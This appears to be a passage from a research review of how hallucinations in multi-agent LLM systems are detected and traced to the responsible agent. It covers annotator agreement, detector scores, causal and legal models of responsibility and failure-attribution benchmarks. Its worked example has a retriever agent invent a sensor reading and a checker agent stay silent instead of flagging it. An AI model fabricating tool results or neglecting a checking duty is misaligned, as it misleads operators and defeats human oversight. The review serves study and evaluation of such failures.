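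Badave and colleagues attribute the low kappas for logical and referential errors to genuine ambiguity, arguing that two qualified reviewers might legitimately disagree. They may be right, but they would need labels from two reviewers to show it. The kappas could also be low because the judge is bad at finding these errors.

### How well do people agree?

In studies that did compare people with each other, agreement varied widely depending on what they had to judge. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared models' answers with verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), pairs of trained native speakers compared an original text with an edited version and decided whether the edit had introduced a hallucination and, if so, what type. Average kappa ranged from 0.74 for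 Hindi to 0.83 for English.

Judging whether a source supports an answer seems to be harder. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labelled answers as supported or unfaithful, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.46 on the cases with three votes. The researchers had picked answers that shared few words with the reference answer, which probably made the task harder than usual.

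Agent runs show a similar contrast. The annotators for *AgentHallu* (2026) initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, but a run counted as hallucinated only if its final answer differed from the known correct answer. They agreed on the category of hallucination 81.9% of the time. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe agent runs. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, but only 67.3% for the way the agent failed, the label closest to Trajel's types.

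Trajel's question is more like the harder ones, because a reviewer has to decide what the evidence supports and what the task requires. If two people would agree on these runs with a kappa of about 0.46, the judge is already about as consistent with people as another person would be, but if they would reach 0.8, the judge is a poor substitute for a person. To find out, a second reviewer could relabel 50 runs in about eight hours. The sample should include extra runs with rare error types, because a random 50 would contain only about four with referential errors.

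### The trained detectors

Badave and colleagues trained three detectors that read different amounts of each run. BERT, a small language model, read one step at a time. An NLI model compared each step with the steps before it. Longformer, a model built for long texts, read the whole run.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.548 | 0.639 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| NLI model | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.689 |
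| Longformer | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.533 | 0.599 |

The NLI model had the highest AUC, so it was the best at ranking. Its F1 was still lower than BERT's, because F1 depends on the detector's threshold between yes and no.

The three detectors' F1 scores can't be fairly compared with the 0.812 for flagging every run, though all three are far below it. Badave and colleagues calculated 0.812 on data in which 68.3% of the runs were hallucinated, and the detectors' scores can't have come from such data. Out of 100 such runs, about 68 would be hallucinated, and the NLI model, with a recall of 0.643, would catch about 44 of them. Its precision was 0.500, so half of its flags were false alarms. It would therefore also have flagged about 44 clean runs, but there would be only 32.

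The test data must therefore have contained a smaller share of hallucinations, at most about 61% for the NLI model. The model's F1 would be higher than the F1 from flagging every item only if the share was below about 39%. The test set may also have been tiny, since a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.643 could come from as few as 14 hallucinated items, of which the model caught nine. With so little data, the differences in AUC between the three detectors may be due to chance. The LLM judge's F1 score comes from the full set of runs, so the F1 scores can't support Badave and colleagues' inference that the judge is better than a trained detector.

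Badave and colleagues expected the NLI model to label conclusions that don't follow as neutral, which is reasonable. They also expected it to label references to nonexistent results as contradictions, which is odd. If the earlier steps never mention a vibration test, for example, they neither confirm nor rule out that there was one, so an ordinary NLI model should label a reference to its results as neutral.

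"Contradiction" would be the right label if the model could treat the record as complete, since any test missing from a complete record didn't happen. Training on Trajel might teach a model to do this. But the paper gives only overall scores for the trained detectors, so readers can't tell whether the NLI model detected any referential errors, or whether any detector was best at the error types it was meant for.

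### A flag that may repeat the label

AssetOpsBench gives each run several yes-or-no quality flags. The flag for "clarity and justification" was the strongest predictor of hallucination, stronger than any detector. Of the runs without this flag, 94.3% were hallucinated, compared with 9.1% of the runs with it. Using the flag's absence to predict hallucination gives an AUC of 0.908. Badave and colleagues conclude that lightweight monitors based on such flags are the most practical way to detect hallucinations while agents are working.

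This result is probably inflated. The paper describes runs without the flag as "lacking clear, grounded reasoning", which is close to its definition of hallucination. If the flag records whether the agent justified its answer, and the reviewer then judges whether the evidence supported that answer, the flag partly repeats the label. The task-completion flag (AUC 0.853) has the same problem because it overlaps with procedural hallucination.

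AssetOpsBench sets the flags at the end of a run, which is too late to stop an agent partway through. Patel and colleagues get flags such as task completion from an LLM judge that is given the expected answer, and the clarity flag presumably comes from a similar process. A plant operator with a new question has no expected answer to give the judge.

The AUC for clarity is somewhat uncertain because 12 runs are missing flags. The published rates imply that 154 of the 213 runs with complete flags were hallucinated. The reviewers gave a type of hallucination to 154 runs in the whole dataset, so the 12 incomplete runs must all have been clean. Depending on what their missing flags would have been, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.92.

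A warning signal could still be useful. A fair test would decide whether to flag each run partway through, without using the expected answer, and have the finished run labeled by someone who hadn't seen that decision.

### One plant and one framework

All the runs come from one simulated industrial site and one framework for coordinating agents. Badave and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields or designs. The proportions of the types seem especially likely to change, because scope errors depend on how the designers divided the work, and a single-agent system would have few boundaries to cross.

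Even within Trajel, the differences between models are uncertain. With 42 runs each, the 95% range for the hallucination rate is roughly 38% to 67% for Model_6 and 67% to 90% for Model_17. Those two probably differ, but the ranking of the models between them could easily change. The runs also aren't fully independent, because the models answered the same questions and several may have failed on the same hard ones.

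The counts by position in the run need similar care, because many runs are short and the paper doesn't give the number that reached each position. The count peaked at 63 hallucinations on the third task and fell to nine by the eighth. Badave and colleagues suggest that the risk rises as context accumulates and falls as the remaining work narrows. However, if only ten runs had an eighth task, nine hallucinations there would make it the riskiest position.

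Nobody seems to have published a replication by early December 2026. The closest later work is *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 agents on 3,414 legal questions and used an LLM judge to check the full runs for 27 kinds of error. The judge found at least one error in 89.0% to 98.7% of each agent's runs. These rates are high partly because, among questions with a fixed answer, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on every attempt. The error categories include skipped steps and misread tool results but not an agent acting outside its role, so the study can't confirm or refute Trajel's figures for scope errors.

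The original runs would make a direct replication easier. Badave and colleagues promise to release them once the paper is accepted, but the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, doesn't link to a dataset. In the abstract on that page, they also claim that trajectory-aware detection "significantly outperforms standard post-hoc verification". Their experiments don't include a detector that reads only the final answer, so that comparison still needs to be made.

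## If one agent repeats another's error, which one has hallucinated?

Trajel's reviewers had to record the step where each hallucination began. That step is harder to identify when agents work in a team, because a false statement may pass through several of them before anyone notices.

Suppose a user asks four agents whether Chiller 6 needs attention. The retriever requests the water temperature at noon on Tuesday and gets an empty reply, but tells the analyst that the water was 14°C. The plant's limit is 10°C, so the analyst correctly calculates that the water was 4 degrees too warm and recommends an inspection. The writer puts the temperature and the recommendation in a report. The checker is responsible for comparing every figure with the tool results and could stop the report by objecting, but it does nothing. The user sends a technician, who finds that the water was 7°C all day and the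 chiller is fine.

The retriever clearly hallucinated. But the analyst and the writer repeated a false figure without inventing anything, and the checker wrote nothing.

### Do colleagues' messages count as evidence?

The verdict on the analyst depends on what its evidence set contains.

| Agent | What it wrote | If only tool results count | If colleagues' messages count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The water was at 14°C. | Unsupported | Unsupported |
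| Analyst | The water was 4 degrees too warm, so the chiller needs an inspection. | Unsupported | Supported |
| Writer | Both of these statements | Unsupported | Supported |
| Checker | Nothing | No claim to judge | No claim to judge |

Badave and colleagues' definitions give conflicting answers. Their evidence set contains only earlier observations, so the analyst's claim is unsupported if the retriever's 14°C figure appears only in a thought. But they define a referential hallucination as a reference to something absent from all the earlier steps, including thoughts. The analyst's claim doesn't meet that definition, because the figure appears in the first step. Their NLI detector also takes the whole history as its premise, so it could find that the retriever's invented figure entails the analyst's claim.

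If agents' messages count as evidence, a false report counts as consistent with the evidence even though no instrument measured 14°C. Agents could also support each other's claims in a circle. Once the writer had repeated the retriever's figure, the retriever could cite the writer's report as evidence for it.

If only tool results count as evidence, the report is judged a hallucination, as it should be, but so is the analyst's output, even though the analyst only placed ordinary trust in a colleague. Dividing work among specialists saves little work if each has to repeat what the others did, and the analyst may not even have access to the sensor tool. One invented claim would also count as a hallucination by three agents, and an engineer who relied on those counts might waste time rewriting the analyst's instructions.

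We can avoid both problems by judging the claim and the agent separately:

inherited(c) ≡ (Eₜ⁺ and Mₜ together support c) ∧ (Eₜ⁺ alone does not support c)

originated(c) ≡ Eₜ⁺ and Mₜ together do not support c

Here c is a claim an agent makes at step t, Eₜ⁺ contains the earlier tool calls and their replies, and Mₜ contains the messages the agent has received from other agents. The task specification and background knowledge can help support a claim in either formula. The retriever originated the 14°C figure, and the analyst and writer inherited it. An inherited claim is still unsupported, so the report fails, but the claim counts only against the agent that originated it.

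If the analyst had miscalculated and reported that the water was 5 degrees too warm, that error would have originated with the analyst. The analyst would also have made an error of its own if it had seen the empty reply and still accepted the retriever's figure, because it would not have been justified in trusting the retriever over evidence it could see.

The annotators for *AgentHallu* followed a similar rule. When a step only passed on an earlier error, they assigned the hallucination to the step where the error began.

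An agent that faithfully passes on another's error is a conduit, a label Du and Chen use in their audits. The writer is a clear example, while the analyst is borderline because it added its own conclusion. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) treats a later wrong step as only a carrier unless it adds a new error, substantially transforms the old one or makes a consequential decision about what happens next. Recommending an inspection could be such a decision, even though the analyst's reasoning was sound.

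### Recording where each claim came from

A checker can separate inherited errors from new ones only if it can trace each claim to its source. One remedy is to attach a link to the source to each claim. The 14°C figure would then come with a link to the sensor tool's reply, and the analyst could see that the reply was empty.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how such records affect claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having too little evidence to support or refute. They passed each claim through five agents and asked every agent for a "concise verified summary", although none had anything to verify the claim with. In one version, the agents exchanged plain text. In the other, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to pass them on. The table gives the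 results after the fifth agent.

| Chain | Version | Claims with the same meaning as the original | Average share of unsupported added details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model at every stage | Plain text | 62.7% | 31.1% |
| Same model at every stage | With records | 97.0% | 2.1% |
| Five different models | Plain text | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| Five different models | With records | 95.7% | 2.9% |

Agents that exchange plain text evidently relay information unreliably, so an error that looks inherited may be partly new. The records made a large difference, but they may not account for all of it. Agents in the version with records also returned the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged them to copy it, and Cao and Dou leave the effect of each component to future work. All the models were also small.

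The records preserve a claim whether or not it is true, and the framework neither verifies claims nor blocks them. It would deliver "14°C" to the user more reliably than plain text. The framework helps only if somebody reads the label "unsupported" and acts on it, and the label is sometimes lost. In the chain of different models, the fourth agent returned all the information correctly only 64.6% of the time.

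The researchers in that experiment already knew the claims were unsupported. In our example, the retriever would have to supply the label, and an agent that invents a reading could also name the sensor tool as its source. It is safer for the software to link each figure to a tool call, and for a program to check that the tool's reply contains the figure.

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a stricter system from Islamic scholarship. Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Scholars recorded the full chain of people who had passed on each report, graded each person's reliability, and graded the chain by its weakest member. They judged the content separately, because a reliable chain can still pass on a faulty text. Raja applies the same rules to agents, so a careful analyst and writer can't make up for an unreliable retriever.

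The system also lets independent chains raise a claim's grade, but the analyst and the writer don't count as two sources for the 14°C figure because both got it from the retriever.

The accuracy of a grade depends on the evidence behind it. In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, Raja's method recovered the right grades for three of four sources. It missed the source with the highest error rate, which appeared too rarely in the sample used for grading.

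Few systems seem to keep records this complete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, reports that systems often record sources or tool calls but seldom connect them to support for individual claims across agents.

### The earliest decisive error

To decide who was responsible for the wasted visit, we need to ask separately whose output lacked support, whose error caused the failure and who breached a duty. Even a complete record of where the figure came from doesn't settle this. If the water had happened to be at 14°C, the visit would have been useful and there would be no failure to explain, but the retriever's claim would still have lacked support and the checker would still have breached its duty.

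The usual method for finding the cause comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the run we would get by correcting the mistake that agent i made at step t. Then:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

A mistake is decisive if Δ(i, t) = 1, meaning that correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the one with the smallest t:

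(i\*, t\*) = the earliest pair (i, t) for which Δ(i, t) = 1

In our example, the retriever's step qualifies because an accurate report of the empty reply would have prevented the visit. But an accurate report from the writer would have prevented it too. Correcting almost any step in a chain can stop an error, so without a further rule the test would often pick out every step. Choosing the earliest one identifies where the error entered, and it is a sensible place for a repair because every later step benefits. *DCFA* (2026) gives a similar reason for looking for the decisive error rather than listing every error, calling it the most actionable point for repair.

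But the earliest error isn't always the most important one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss a legal example in which one person drops a lighted cigarette near a forest. The fire is about to go out when a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. If the second person would not have started a fire alone, preventing either act would have saved the forest. The earliest-error rule picks the person with the cigarette, whereas the legal scholars Hart and Honoré name only the person with the oil.

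In such cases, *DeFA* (2026) instead compares how directly each error explains the failure. Even Zhang, Yin and colleagues say their human annotators selected the "most severe" mistakes, which are not necessarily the earliest.

The definition also leaves some doubt about what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues specify that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means correcting all the later steps, the run will nearly always succeed, and even a harmless slip at the start could count as decisive. Liao and colleagues instead let the run continue from the corrected step. This seems the better reading, but a second, unrelated error later in the run can then hide the first by making the run fail anyway.

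### When the formula finds nobody, or the wrong agent

Suppose a second retriever, which searches the maintenance records, invents a vibration alarm in the same run. Either the temperature or the alarm would have been enough for the analyst to recommend an inspection. If we correct only one of them and let the run continue, the technician still goes out because of the other. Neither invention is therefore decisive, although they are the only false information in the run.

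An error that never took effect can cause the same problem. Suppose the invented alarm arrives after the user has already sent the technician because of the temperature. If the first retriever had reported the temperature correctly, the alarm would have brought out the technician a little later. Correcting the temperature therefore doesn't prevent a wasted visit, so the formula clears the retriever that actually caused the visit.

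The checker is a different problem because it took no action that we could correct. The formula covers only the agent that acts at each step, so it can't select a silent agent. Even if we added the checker's silence as a final step, the earliest-error rule would still select the retriever.

Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected, an agent with a role such as verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labelled as responsible for it. This suggests that agents may often neglect a duty to check, but Du and Chen inferred that duty from the names of the roles, and not every orchestrator has to check other agents' work.

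### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists study these problems under the name of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the but-for test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The decisive-error formula is a version of this test.

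In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test wrongly rules her out as a cause, just as it ruled out the retriever when the alarm came late.

Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution describes a situation with variables and equations. For the original run with one retriever, each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

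recommended = invented

reported = recommended

visit = reported × silent

The technician makes a wasted visit only if the writer reports the problem and the checker doesn't flag it. We test a cause by changing its value and working through the equations again.

Under Halpern's 2015 version, we may also freeze other variables at the values they actually had. In the late-alarm case, the alarm did not send anyone, so we freeze that fact and remove the invented temperature. Nobody then visits, so the temperature is a cause. Removing the alarm makes no difference whatever we freeze, so the alarm is not a cause. A cause must also be minimal, so it can't include irrelevant events.

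Under this version, when either of two errors would have been enough to produce the outcome, the cause is the pair, and each error is only part of it.

Chockler and Halpern extend an earlier version of the definition to measure how critical each cause was. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

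In the original run, changing any one of the four agents' contributions prevents the visit, so each agent has k = 0 and a degree of 1. If two retrievers each invent a reading and either reading is enough to cause the visit, we have to remove one before the visit depends on the other. Each retriever then has k = 1 and a degree of ½, while the analyst, the writer and the checker still have a degree of 1. If the analyst needed both readings to recommend an inspection, each retriever would also have a degree of 1.

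These degrees of responsibility need not sum to one, because they are not shares of a total. In the original run they sum to 4. When a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter's vote mattered. The degrees then sum to 11/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

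An insurer dividing a bill would need shares, and game theory offers a way to calculate them. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) contrasts Chockler and Halpern's degrees with the Shapley value, which divides a total among the participants. In the case of two sufficient inventions, suppose for simplicity that only the two retrievers and the checker share the cost. We consider all six orders in which their failures could be added and note which failure completes the set needed for a wasted visit. The checker's silence does so in four orders and each invention in one, so the checker gets ⅔ and each retriever ⅙. The shares sum to one, but the checker gets the largest although it invented nothing, because its silence was necessary for the wasted visit and neither invention was.

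Neither calculation accounts for what an agent could have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility we would expect an agent to have given the information available before the act. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one marksman has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

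This helps when the analyst has ordinary trust in the retriever. Suppose the retriever invents 2% of its readings, every invention leads to a wasted visit unless the checker objects, and the checker objects 90% of the time. The analyst's degree of blame for passing on a reading is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. Chockler and Halpern also let us judge blame by what an agent *should* have known. If the analyst should have looked at the empty reply, its blame rises to 0.10.

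The retriever had the empty reply, so its blame is also 0.10. That is oddly low for the agent that made up the figure, and a better checker would lower it further. A good checker makes harm less likely, but it doesn't make inventing a reading acceptable. To judge whether the retriever acted acceptably, we need to know what it was required to do.

### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Du and Chen follow the law of negligence in making separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm. The table applies this approach to our example, where the harm is one wasted visit, using duties a designer might have registered. Its last column covers causation.

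| Agent | Claim about the temperature | Duty | Breach | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Originated | Report only values that a tool returned | Yes | 1 |
| Analyst | Inherited | Apply the limit correctly to the reading it receives | No | 1 |
| Writer | Inherited | Report the analyst's findings unchanged | No | 1 |
| Checker | None | Compare every figure with the tool results | Yes | 1 |

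Du and Chen find an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and helped cause the outcome. The retriever and the checker meet both conditions. The analyst and the writer were involved but not culpable, and the writer is also labelled a conduit. Only the retriever hallucinated, in the sense of originating an unsupported claim. The checker was just as much a cause of the visit, but it would be strange to call its silence a hallucination, and Badave and colleagues' formula can't be applied to the checker because it produced no output.

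If the technician had been coming that day anyway for a routine service, the retriever would still have broken its rule, but Du and Chen would not count it as a cause of the visit.

To calculate the degrees, they first discard any message whose effect never reached the outcome, such as the late alarm. A transcript alone isn't enough to identify these messages. In one of their tests, two incidents have identical transcripts, but in one incident a second command was locked out before it could affect anything. Anyone who reads only the transcripts has to give both the same verdict, and will be wrong about one.

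They then give each remaining cause a degree of 1/(|X| + |F|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |F| is the number of other events frozen at their actual values. Two sufficient inventions form one cause with two events, and nothing needs freezing, so each retriever again gets ½. An agent's final degree is the highest degree of any cause it belongs to.

Omissions need special treatment because there are so many of them. The user or the plant manager could also have prevented the visit by reading the thermometer. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone can't capture causation, and adds assumptions about what normally happens. A checker that normally checks but didn't is then a better candidate for a cause than a user who normally trusts reports. Du and Chen use a simpler rule and consider an omission only if somebody had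 a duty to act. Duty therefore affects their causal findings as well as their findings of breach.

This helps to explain why, in their experiment with school maths problems, 138 of 145 harmful incidents across three sets involved both a solver and the agent that combines the solvers' answers. They had expected joint causes to be rare. The combining agent would have prevented nearly all of these failures if it had carried out its declared duty, so its breach was a cause alongside the solver's error. A designer who adds more checkers should expect more agents to be jointly responsible.

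The verdict on the analyst also depends on which duties its designers gave it. If they had required it to open the original tool result, the same decision to trust the retriever would have breached a duty. Du and Chen offer their findings to inform human and legal judgment, not to replace it.

### When every agent acts reasonably

Sometimes agents cause a failure together even though none of them has invented anything or breached a constraint. Suppose ten agents each control one of a building's ten chillers. Each decides to shut its chiller down for cleaning at 3 a.m. on Sunday, when demand is lowest. The building needs at least three chillers running, so it overheats when all ten shut down at once.

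Every agent had good evidence that demand would be low, so none hallucinated. There is no decisive error either, because no decision was a mistake, and keeping one chiller running would still have left nine off. The degree of responsibility does identify the agents involved. Each agent's degree is ⅓, because two other chillers would have to stay on before the outcome depended on that agent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that failures can emerge from interactions between agents. A reviewer who reads one agent's log at a time may miss them. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for each type of error in the whole run before identifying which agents were responsible, and it allows for more than one responsible agent.

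Du and Chen's method can handle the overheating because the overheating begins at a definite moment. They exclude harm that builds up without a definite start, such as the waste from many agents choosing slightly wasteful settings for a year. For the chillers, they would find that ten agents contributed and none breached a duty, which suggests that the fault lies in how people designed the system. The designers could make one agent responsible for approving all shutdowns, and that agent would then breach its duty if it let all ten go ahead.

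## How reliably can errors be traced to the right agent?

We know the retriever invented the 14°C figure only because we wrote the example. An engineer investigating a real failure has to work out which agent went wrong, and when, from a log that may run to more than a hundred steps. Researchers call this failure attribution. To measure how well software does it, they collect failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error.

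### Results on Who&When

Most of this research uses Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in May 2025. It contains 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer practical questions, often by browsing the web. Software assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, which average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average 51.6 steps.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed those until they agreed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked language models to find the errors. The models either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake they noticed, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

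A step accuracy of 14.2% is hardly better than guessing. Liao and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at 19.1% for the short runs and 4.2% for the long ones, an average of 12% to 14% depending on how the two are weighted.

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues reported much better results. Their method works backwards from the wrong final answer and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat a failing approach. These checks leave at most four candidate steps, and a language model then judges whether repairing each one would have corrected the final answer.

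The newest results, from November, are similar. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also traces backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or names that recur across steps. The model gets detailed records of the steps found this way and a short overview of the rest. It also gets the correct answer, which Liao and colleagues withheld. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method was right.

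| Method and model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.5 | 39.7 | 62.1 | 3.4 |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Luo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.9 | 52.4 | 62.1 | 27.6 |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.3 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 29.3 |
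| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4 | 52.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |

Over all 184 runs, Liao and colleagues found the right step in 44.6% and Luo and colleagues in 44.6% to 46.7%. With so few runs, the margin of error is about seven points, so these figures can't show which method is better. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, does as well here as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is a little surprising. Perhaps the method matters more than the model, or perhaps doubtful labels are lowering every score.

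Published scores for older methods may also be too high for a fair comparison. The method CHIEF has a published score of 29.3% for finding the right step in the long runs. When Luo and colleagues reran it with their own models and set-up, it scored 13.8% with one model and 10.3% with another.

Agent accuracy can overstate how well a model locates errors. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may speak many times in one run, so a prediction can name the right agent but the wrong step. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read whole logs at once, it named the right agent in 36 of the 58 long runs but the right step in only two, so an engineer relying on its answers would usually have changed the wrong step of the right agent.

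### Longer runs and easier tests

Accuracy drops further on longer logs. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, this time without giving it the correct answers. It found the exact step in 21.8% of runs with one model and 23.6% with another. When guesses within five steps counted as correct, it was right about a third of the time. Its guesses were off by 35 steps on average.

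Accuracy is much higher on some test sets. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the failures in Who&When Pro were created by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The location of each error is therefore not in dispute, but inserted errors seem easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute* (2026), the small, old model Qwen2.5-14B found the right step in 62.3% of the Who&When Pro runs, compared with 23.9% on a set of natural failures called TraceElephant. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because models already get nearly all of them right.

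A step's position can also reveal the answer. In *RecordRoute*'s results, always naming the first step is right 34.8% of the time on Who&When Pro and 5.5% on TraceElephant. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing test sets. On TraceElephant, it is right 2.3% of the time. A score is therefore worth comparing with the best fixed guess for the same test set, which may be far more accurate than a random guess.

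### Tracing a wrong answer

Who&When covers failures of any kind, whereas *AgentHallu*, from January 2026, tests whether models can find the step responsible for a hallucination. Its 693 runs come from seven agent frameworks and average 7.6 steps, and 443 of them contain hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models tested, locating the step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for guessing. Accuracy depended on run length here too. GPT-5's fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

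The paper's summary also gives a score of 11.6% for hallucinations in tool use. The detailed results show that this is the average of the five proprietary models, although the summary's wording suggests that it is Gemini's score. Gemini got 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of the five, 19.4%. GPT-5 got 4.9%, below the 7.2% for guessing. It may have kept choosing the step where the damage became visible instead of the step that caused it.

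These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs, because the researchers removed the easy cases before the test. Four models judged every run, and the researchers dropped any run on which all four agreed about both the label and the responsible step. At least three of the four judges were also among the models tested, so the selection removed runs that those models had all got right.

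*AgentHallu*'s definition of hallucination matters more for our purposes. It depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it would pass an invented claim that happened to lead to a correct answer and count a faithful report of an out-of-date web page as a hallucination. The 41.1% therefore measures how well a model finds the origin of a wrong answer, and we don't know how well it would find the origin of an unsupported one.

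### Is there one right answer?

All these scores treat each failure as having one correct label. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures don't. In their example, one analyst faults an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks that starting with code was a reasonable plan, so they blame different steps for the same failure.

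The MP-Bench dataset has 289 runs. Three experts independently went through every step and marked those they thought contributed to the failure, with no guidance on what the agents should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and a single expert marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

In and colleagues conclude that models seem bad at attributing errors mainly because earlier tests accept only one answer. To test this, they had each model analyse every log three times, ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the steps that most experts marked are near the top of the model's ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random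 ranking.

The experts did disagree, but this argument doesn't show that their disagreement caused the low scores. They marked every harmful step, so two experts could agree on the worst mistake and still differ on minor ones. The ranking measure also gives partial credit, so its scores were bound to be higher than those from a test that requires the exact step. A fairer comparison would score the same model outputs with both measures.

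*AgentHallu* gives some evidence that human disagreement doesn't fully explain models' low accuracy. Its annotators initially agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time, nearly twice the best model's accuracy. But they started from suggestions generated by language models, which may have made them agree more than they would have on their own.

People also agree better when they have a common rule and a complete record. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the TraceElephant set from 220 failed runs. Before any discussion, their annotators' agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. A value of 0.64 still leaves plenty of disagreement, but it suggests that the question usually has an answer that trained people can find.

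Some of the disagreement in other datasets may come from missing information. The Who&When logs include what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of those cases can't be attributed reliably for this reason. When they removed the inputs and the system description from their own data, their agent-based method found the right step in 17% of runs instead of 30%, and the right agent in 54% instead of 66%. Keeping full records is probably the cheapest way for anyone running a plant to improve attribution.

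A shared rule makes annotators consistent, but other researchers may choose a different one. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they blame that agent, because the run was still recoverable until then. In our four-agent example, they would blame the checker, provided the log included a step for it, whereas the retriever is at fault under the earliest-error rule in Who&When. A program that was always right under one rule would be wrong about this run under the other.

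When no single correction would rescue the run, *DCFA* defines the decisive error as the one whose correction would help most. It estimates this by how closely the new answer's wording would match the correct answer's, which is a poor guide when a single wrong digit matters. *SIRCA* (2026) includes runs with more than one root cause, and one of its scores counts a prediction as correct if it names any of them. That seems fairer for the run in which two retrievers each invented a reading.

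### Repairing the step and running it again

Another way to test a diagnosis is to correct the suspected step, let the agents continue from there and see whether they succeed. Liao and colleagues discuss counterfactuals, as does *DCFA*, but both ask a language model to predict what would have happened instead of rerunning the agents. Chen and colleagues did rerun their systems, and their step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs out of 220.

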